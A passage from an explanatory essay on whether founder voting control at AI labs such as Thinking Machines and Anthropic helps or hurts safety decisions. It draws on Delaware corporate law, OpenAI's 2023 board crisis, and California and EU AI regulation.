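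Finding evidence has become harder too. Delaware shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, but the new law mostly limits them to formal documents such as board minutes and annual accounts, and usually excludes emails. Large investors can negotiate for more information in their contracts, but employees who hold a few shares generally cannot.

Opponents of the law argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears these cases. The question reached the state's Supreme Court in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, in which a shareholder of an energy company challenged its purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. In February 2026 the court upheld the law, including its application to deals made before it passed.

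Thinking Machines' status as a public benefit corporation gives a small investor little extra protection. Delaware lets shareholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's stated purpose, but only if they together own at least 2 per cent of its shares. At the 2025 valuation, a 2 per cent stake was worth about $240 million, nearly five times the reported minimum investment. Directors also have wide discretion over how to balance the two.

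Courts could matter more if a founder wanted to leave than if she wanted to stay. When a technology company hires a lab's staff and licenses its models, it might pay the founder hundreds of millions of dollars personally and leave the lab with a modest licence fee. The investors would then have a serious case, because she would be using her control to get something they did not. Their case would be much weaker if she kept all the money in the lab and spent it badly.

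### What would settle the disagreement

A new charter would be the best evidence for or against Garfinkle's prediction that founders have to earn their control again. A company normally has to file an amended charter with the state to create another class of preferred stock. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware company and closes its round, anyone could compare the new charter with the 2025 version. An end date on Murati's extra votes, or a condition that she stay on as chief executive, would support the prediction.

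Even then, investors might not be the reason for the change. In June 2026 Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*), so she might limit her own votes voluntarily.

Unchanged terms would support Goodwin, but only weakly if the round closed at $40 billion, because a founder whose company has more than tripled in value in about a year still has plenty of bargaining power, even if she had hoped for $50 billion. A failed round would be a harder test. Garfinkle would be right about at least one founder if investors walked away because of her board vote and came back after she had given it up. A failure over the price or the departures would not settle much.

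## Whether founder control makes safety decisions better or worse

When investors refuse to fund a founder or researchers leave her lab, the reason is usually money or how she runs the lab. Both groups might stay with a founder who rushed out a dangerous but popular AI model, and leave one who held back a profitable model for six months of testing. The pressures that restrain a controlling founder's commercial decisions may therefore do little to improve safety, and could make it worse.

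### How control could protect a cautious founder

A chief executive can usually postpone a release without a board vote, but the board can fire her for it. Suppose a lab finishes a model that gives alarmingly good advice on making pathogens, and its founder, who is also chief executive, wants six months to fix it. Her investors were counting on the release to attract new funding. On an ordinary board, their directors might win enough votes to replace her with someone who would release the model now. If her own board vote is weighted to outnumber theirs, they can't, and she can wait for as long as the lab's cash lasts.

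A founder who controls the board can also block a sale of her lab if she expects the buyer to drop its safeguards.

Researchers who worry about safety may consider founder control when they choose an employer, because a founder's promise to be careful is more credible if investors cannot make her break it. Anthropic gave its co-founders extra votes in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that one aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

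### What control takes away

Voting control also protects a founder who wants to release a model quickly. If her directors read the test results on a pathogen model and wanted to delay its release, they could only advise her to wait. They could not dismiss her or require outside experts to test the model first.

A founder's priorities may also change. A founder who was cautious in her lab's first year may, by its fifth, be behind her rivals and have a huge computing bill. If her voting control has no end date, she can still act on whatever she values by then, and people who accepted her control because of her early views on safety cannot take it back.

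A sincere founder can still be wrong, for example if she decides that moving fast is the safe choice because a less careful lab will otherwise get there first. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley to the Associated Press as a set of "echo chambers" whose members believe their work is good for humanity (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors from outside that circle could test a founder's reasoning, but only if she has to persuade them.

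I think the safety argument for founder control justifies less power than Murati reportedly has. A founder needs to be able to delay a release or refuse a sale without losing her job. But a majority of the board's votes also lets her approve a release or sale that every other director opposes. A lab could instead require both the founder and a group of independent directors to approve each major release.

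Suppose the founder and the directors would each wrongly approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block 10 per cent of safe ones. If both must approve a release and they judge independently, they will approve 4 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 20 per cent if the founder decides alone. But they will also block 19 per cent of safe models instead of 10 per cent. Fewer dangerous models are stopped if the directors rely on the founder for information, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

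There seems to be no documented safety decision at a pre-product lab that depended on founder control. Murati reportedly refused to sell Thinking Machines to Meta, but nobody has reported that safety was the reason or that her investors wanted the sale. Safe Superintelligence has stayed out of the product market, as its founders planned, but its control terms are not public. The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, but both already had products when the relevant events occurred.

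### Whether investor directors would do better

Investors ask for board seats mainly to protect their money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the seats as a way to reduce the risk of buying shares in a start-up. A dangerous product can lead to lawsuits, bans and lost customers, so protecting the investment sometimes protects the public too, but a company can lose no more than it is worth, even if the harm to the public is greater.

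Suppose a lab is worth $12 billion, and releasing a model now instead of in six months would add $500 million to its value. The early release also has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which would bankrupt the lab.

| Expected effect of releasing early | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Gain to shareholders from the earlier release | $500 million |
| Loss to shareholders if the lab goes bankrupt | $120 million |
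| Damage to others that the lab could not pay for | $880 million |

Shareholders come out $380 million ahead, so an investor director who considered only their interests would vote for the release, although the expected damage is twice the gain.

A founder who owned 15 per cent of the lab would gain $57 million from releasing early. She would still choose to wait if she gave each dollar of damage to other people about 7 per cent of the weight she gave her own money. If she owned the whole lab, that weight would have to be 43 per cent. A controlling founder with a small stake therefore loses less money by being careful, because her investors bear most of the cost of delay. But they would also bear most of the financial loss if she released a dangerous model to become famous, so the decision depends more on her character when her stake is smaller.

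Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the company's directors because the board appeared to have no system for overseeing food safety (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). A lab's directors would therefore be wise to ask for regular reports on dangerous capabilities. The duty does not specify how much risk they may accept, though, and a lawsuit of this kind comes after the harm.

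### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had no investor directors. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors were supposed to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. In 2023 the six directors were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. The board made Murati, then chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman said she was the only manager who had known in advance.

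According to press reports that Fan and Nguyen collected, by Saturday the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and staff. On Sunday, the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab.

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow them unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Fan and Nguyen report almost 670 signatures out of 700 employees, while 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) gives more than 700 out of about 770. In their letter to the board, the employees wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Murati also signed it. Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the board.

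Supporters of founder control can argue that a few directors with no money at stake almost destroyed a valuable company without explaining why. Safety might have suffered too, because staff who moved to Microsoft would have done similar work at a company that no nonprofit controlled. On this view, a lab's mission is safer with a founder who believes in it and can't be fired suddenly.

Critics can reply that Altman got his job back without controlling votes, so a chief executive with loyal staff and investors hardly needs more protection. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but investors pushed to reverse the decision. Many employees had a financial reason to agree with the investors, because they were reportedly about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If Altman had also held a weighted vote, the directors could not have dismissed him at all.

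The dismissal is an imperfect test of either argument because it may not have been about safety. A law firm later investigated it for OpenAI, and in its summary of the findings the company blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But trust also matters for safety, because directors can't stop a release they don't know about. Fortune (2024) reports that the board had apparently not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT.

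The crisis seems to be a stronger argument for better preparation than for founder control. Murati now says the board had no transition plan and gave little thought to transparency or keeping the team together. If the directors had told the staff what Altman had done and had a permanent successor ready, they might have kept more employees, but they would still have had to deal with Microsoft's job offers.

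### Murati's case for checks on AI leaders

Murati discussed the crisis again at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. She said OpenAI would probably have imploded if she hadn't acted, but she stood by the feedback about Altman she had given the board. Asked whether people should trust the leaders of AI companies, she said that governance and decision-making "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. She thinks people pay too much attention to leaders' characters, since well-meaning people can also misjudge the consequences of a decision (*Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026)).

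Her own reported powers are hard to reconcile with what she said, which is also the critics' main argument against founder control. If the terms from 2025 are in force, every contested decision of the Thinking Machines board depends on her, though she may have accepted limits that nobody has reported.

As a different kind of check, Murati wants people outside the labs to have the knowledge and tools to judge AI for themselves. She said this was partly why Thinking Machines had taken "a more open approach". Anyone can download its Inkling models, so outside researchers can test them without the lab's permission and publish any problems they find.

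That is a real check on what the lab says about its models, but not on its decision to release them. Once people have copies of a model, the lab cannot get them back, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Releasing a model this way is therefore among the decisions that would benefit most from a second opinion beforehand. Murati's directors may well have supported the release of Inkling, but with her reported votes she would not have needed their support.

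### What public benefit status adds

Because Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, its directors do not always have to put profit first. The law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the advantage to the Associated Press with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the effect on the public.

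This helps protect a cautious founder. If she turned down a high offer because the buyer had a poor safety record, her investors would find it harder to win a lawsuit against her.

The status does much less to restrain a reckless founder. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the company's stated purpose, so someone harmed by an AI model could not sue them for failing to balance these interests. Only shareholders can sue, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic expected to be valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and 2 per cent of that would be $30 billion, so going public made such a lawsuit far easier to bring.

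A founder's extra votes don't block these lawsuits, because the threshold for suing is based on shares, not votes. But the shareholders who can sue usually want higher profits, so they might accuse her of being too careful. A large investor that cared about safety would still face a difficult case, because the law protects a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

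A founder who controls the board and the shareholder vote may be able to change the company's purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary company through a normal charter amendment, which usually needs only a simple majority of the shareholder vote. Investors who kept the standard veto over charter changes could stop the founder, but they might welcome the end of the public purpose.

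The company must also tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its purpose. Delaware does not require it to publish this statement or have an outsider check it. Kreps said the real test of these commitments would come when the public benefit became costly. A controlling founder would largely decide how much cost the lab accepted.

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's founders also wanted protection from investors, but they didn't give all the power to one person. The documents for the company's stock-market listing, first published in October 2026, describe two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent the public interest, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of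 the vote on most other matters put to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders' share decides the other three. The table compares this with the reported terms at Thinking Machines.

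| | Thinking Machines, as reported | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board, but only if Murati agrees | The board, where the trust elects the majority |
| Who has the most power in shareholder votes | The founding team, with 100 votes per share | Seven co-founders, who decide by majority |
| When the founders' extra power ends | No reported end date | When fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days |

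When founders' shares carry extra votes, a founder who is chief executive can control the board that is supposed to supervise her. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders can outvote every other shareholder on most questions, but four directors elected by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could still dismiss him. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so unlike directors who represent investors, they don't gain from an early release.

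The founders also hold their power collectively, so one founder whose views change cannot control the outcome alone. Any four of the seven can decide how to use their share of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, those votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

The trust's directors could block a merger at the board, and the founders could probably defeat one in the shareholder vote, so Anthropic has something close to the double approval described above for this kind of safety decision. Model releases have no such check, because management decides on them and the trustees have no authority over daily operations or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees could respond to a reckless release only by advising the company or replacing directors.

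The trust depends heavily on its members. Existing trustees choose new ones after giving notice to a board committee that includes Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and also a co-founder. At the time of the listing, the trustees were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

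An empty board seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors could therefore have tied a vote, and under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have broken the tie.

Mowshowitz also reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. If Anthropic's staff did the same after the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the trust could lose both the dispute and its formal power.

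The trust has not publicly overruled Anthropic's founders, so its value as a check is unproven. But the company's history shows that investors will accept control by someone other than themselves or the founder. When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it gave the trust the right to choose one of five directors, and the trust's share of the board was due to grow to a majority (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). The co-founders got their extra votes three years later. Murati's investors could have proposed something similar, although she might have refused.

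### Laws that apply whoever holds the votes

Some safety rules apply to a lab regardless of its charter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish basic information when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Only these larger developers face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

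The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, though withdrawal would achieve little if people have already downloaded it.

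Whether these laws apply depends on how many calculations were used to train a model, not on the lab's valuation. A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) and by the number of tokens in its training data. If Inkling used all 975 billion of its parameters for every token, it would pass the European threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 17 trillion. But many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. If Inkling used 50 billion, it would pass the European threshold after about 33 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 330 trillion, far more than developers normally use. The European rules could therefore cover Inkling while California's did not.

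California's stricter rules almost certainly didn't apply to Thinking Machines in 2026, because they depend on the previous year's revenue and the company's first product went on sale only in October 2025. A lab with nothing on sale has even fewer duties, because the European ones mainly apply to models that a company makes available in the EU, and California's publication rules apply at release. Such a lab could train a very powerful model for its own use and have to publish almost nothing.

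California's whistleblower protection applies more widely because it does not depend on revenue or having a product. A developer above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also let employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and must regularly tell their directors about those reports. At a lab with a controlling founder, the directors might learn of a danger but be unable to act, so the right to go to the state attorney general matters more. Researchers whose jobs do not involve managing these risks may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

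The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but it probably does little to help an employee in San Francisco, where Thinking Machines is based.

None of these laws gives a lab's own directors more power to stop a founder. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. That requirement could restrain a founder like Murati only if the law also specified who appoints the committee, whether she can overrule it, and whether her extra votes would count if she joined it.
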